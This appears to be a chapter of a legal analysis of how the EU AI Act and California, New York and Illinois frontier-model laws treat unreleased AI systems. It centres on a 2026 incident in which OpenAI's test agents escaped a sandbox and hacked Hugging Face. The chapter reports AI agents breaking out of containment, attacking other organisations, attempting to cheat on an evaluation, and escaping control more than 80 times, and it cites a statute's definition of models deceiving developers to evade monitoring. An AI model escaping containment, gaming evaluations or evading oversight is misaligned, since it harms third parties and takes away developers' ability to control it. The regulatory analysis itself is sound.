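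## Systems in testing or used only inside a company

Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin only at release, although a developer has to build safeguards into an open-weight model before releasing it. Systems still in testing are largely outside the Act, as are some models that a company uses only for its own work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and regulators in Brussels and California had to work out which of their laws applied.

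### What counts as release

Article 3 of the Act defines "placing on the market" as the first commercial supply of a system or a general-purpose model in the EU, even if it is free. It defines "putting into service" as the supply of a system for its first use there, either to a deployer or for the supplier's own use.

A bank that builds an agent for its own staff therefore puts the agent into service, even if it never sells a copy. But only systems can be put into service, so a company that trains a model and never supplies it to anyone else has neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service.

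Recital 97 partly fills this gap. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

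It is unclear what "always" covers. An AI company might, for example, use an unreleased model to write software. If the software runs a product that the company sells, the model's work seems essential to a service for others, and the exception does not apply. If the model only helps to design its successor, the company can call the work research and development. The word "always" might still bring the model under the Act, but a recital cannot override an article, and the articles contain broad exemptions for research.

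### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a university builds only to study proteins would be exempt. A scientist's use of a commercial chatbot does not make the chatbot exempt.

Article 2(8), which matters more to companies, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before release, including work on a commercial product. It sets no limit on the model's size, the length of the tests or the danger involved. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

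The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 sets conditions for such tests of high-risk systems. An authority must approve the provider's testing plan, and the test can normally last up to six months and be extended once for another six. The people involved must usually give informed consent. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs and must report serious incidents.

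The builder of the recruitment pipeline in Case C could test it on last year's applications without meeting any of these conditions. If an employer tested it on current applicants, Article 60 would apply, and the employer would need a way to set the ranking aside.

Article 60 applies to the founders' agent in Case A only if the agent is high-risk. The founders can run early versions on their own computers without duties under the Act. If one of those versions got online and damaged a stranger's website, the Act would probably not have required them to prevent the damage. Once they give customers a trial version, even for free, they have probably placed it on the market.

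### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that an agent had escaped from a sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called this the first documented case of an agent leaving its test environment and attacking another company's working systems. The incident involved two OpenAI models, including Sol, which Stan described as a flagship.

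The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that hundreds of agents acted together in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI should have contained the agents in its research environment. Stan described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

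Anthropic disclosed an incident similar to OpenAI's, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), an article for Tech Policy Press.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face consisted of models, scaffolds and tools, so they were AI systems under the ordinary meaning of the definitions. The table shows the consequences of each definition at the time of the attack.

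| Definition | Did the agents or their models meet it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI system (EU) | Yes | None if the test came before release, because of Article 2(8) |
| General-purpose model (EU) | Only if the model, or an earlier version of it, was already on the market | Systemic-risk duties, if the model was in that class |
| High-risk system (EU) | No: hacking is not a listed use | None |
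| System under test in real-world conditions (EU) | Doubtful: the test was meant to stay in a closed environment | Few duties, since Article 60 covers only high-risk systems |
| Frontier model (California) | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations | A duty to manage the risks of internal use, but probably none to report the attack |

The Act defines real-world testing partly by its aim, which is to gather data and check compliance outside a simulation, and OpenAI had no such aim. One could still argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents reached the internet, because laboratory work is exempt on the grounds that it stays in the laboratory. But that classification would change little, because the Act has no detailed conditions for real-world tests of systems that are not high-risk.

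The second row of the table is more promising for a regulator. California's complaint against OpenAI describes the agents as running on "experimental versions" of the company's models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its provider develops further is still the same model. If OpenAI was testing a new version of a model that it had already released in the EU, the Commission can say that the model was on the market throughout the testing.

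### Whether the EU's duties begin before release

The European Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If that is correct, OpenAI had these duties for its models during the July test, whether or not it had released them.

The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its release or use. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that will pass the compute threshold can also arise before training starts. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act applied to a model only once customers could buy it.

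Some lawyers disagree and say the research exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The wording of the Act gives them good arguments. The duties in Article 55 apply to a "provider", and Article 3 defines the provider of a model as someone who develops it and places it on the market, so a company that has not released a model is not yet its provider. According to Recital 97, the duties for models should apply once the models are on the market.

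Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. Such a law has an obvious way to deal with a dangerous product on sale, but it was not designed for a model that gets out of the company's systems by itself during testing.

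Gori saw a similar problem in the Product Liability Directive, which lets manufacturers argue in their defense that they lost control of a product unwillingly. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want its system to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

The two readings of the AI Act can be partly reconciled. If a company eventually releases a model, the Commission can ask whether it assessed the risks of developing it, including any escapes during testing. The Commission also has a good case for reviewing a test if it involved a new version of a released model. Its case is much weaker for a separate model that the company never supplies to anyone, because nothing then makes the company its provider. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

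The EU's remedies raise the same difficulty. The AI Office can ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but a company cannot withdraw a model that is not on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, though the last powers he listed were restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which other measures they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

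### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Stan reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Constantin quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying in October that the office's first requests for information went to the providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered three topics, including security and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

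Euronews reported on 14 October 2026 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urged the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about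 themselves.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory concerns how the company prepared for its tests, so the Commission would not have to treat each escaped agent as a product. The Commission would still have to show that the exemption for research does not apply.

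The Commission already seems to treat some testing incidents as reportable. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report required under the Act about an incident in May, when models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the Commission pursues the missing report, it may get an answer on the research exemption without having to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

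### Internal use and incident reports in three states

The three state laws on frontier models do not have this problem, at least on paper, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a large enough model, whether or not it releases the model. Of the three, only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also review its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's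 public records law.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require the framework to cover the developer's own use of its models. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, so an outsider should eventually check whether a developer follows its rules on internal use. California relies on the developer's own account of whether it follows them.

The rules on reporting incidents are weaker. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

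- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

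None of the accounts of the Hugging Face attack mentions deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below the act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. That rules out the first three kinds. The fourth is arguable, since the complaint alleges that hundreds of agents acted together outside the environment meant to contain them. But the state would have to show that this involved deception against OpenAI and that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" also doesn't count.

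SB 53 thus requires developers to plan for a model escaping their controls, but often doesn't require them to report an escape that has happened. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considers its narrower scope a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to have cybersecurity measures and a way to shut a model down in place before training it.

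The first version of New York's act also had a broader rule, which covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description better than it fits anything in SB 53. New York's amended act and the Illinois act use California's term, "critical safety incident". Their deadlines are shorter than California's, but they apply only to incidents that a company must report.

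OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the attack, it asked California to strengthen the act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### California's suit against OpenAI

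California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He had opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites two general laws, neither of which mentions AI. One, the state's unfair competition law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other, a section of the Civil Code, lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, which covers harm or interference affecting a considerable number of people.

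In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were already leaving the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

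He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

These laws are useful to regulators because they apply to conduct, so a court does not have to decide whether an agent is a system or a model, how much computation went into it, or whether it had reached the market. But they give developers little guidance in advance. OpenAI could not have learned from the unfair competition law how well to isolate a test environment, and a judge who orders better safeguards will have to decide what they are.

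Private groups are trying the same approach. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants.

### Arguments for and against duties before release

Legislators had good reasons to exempt research. Recital 25 of the AI Act refers to innovation and freedom of science, and most experiments with AI models endanger nobody. Developers also write safety files from test results, so a law that required a finished file before the first test would be circular. Universities and small firms would find the paperwork hardest to manage.

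Testing also requires developers to do things that would be reckless in a product, such as removing safeguards. Someone testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has to turn off the refusals that would hide the answer. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to draw out the most their models can do. The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments, but a duty to keep every safeguard on would make these tests less informative.

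Yet the same practice makes an unreleased model more dangerous than the version customers eventually get. The unreleased model may be more capable, it may not refuse harmful requests, and its developer may be running hundreds of copies with access to tools. The argument for exempting it depends on the test environment containing it, which regulators cannot take for granted after incidents at three leading companies in one year.

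EU law regulates a comparable risk in biology through Directive 2009/41/EC, which covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms. Laboratories must follow its containment rules even if they never sell anything, and the rules become stricter as the risk increases. A similar law for AI could let developers choose their experiments but require them to isolate the most dangerous ones, monitor them and be able to stop them.

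These duties could apply only to developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute, since they know that figure before the model is ready to test. That would leave out nearly all university research, as well as the founders in Case A, who are testing an agent that runs on a model someone else trained. For the founders, a lighter rule could depend on whether the agent under test can run commands and reach the internet.

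Requiring official approval for each experiment would be much harder to justify. A unit of 36 people could not review every test that the leading companies run, and waiting for permission would delay safety tests too. Requiring prompt, confidential reports of escapes would be less burdensome. The reports should include escapes that do no damage, because a regulator that hears only about disasters cannot see a pattern forming. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office, after the state had begun to investigate, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
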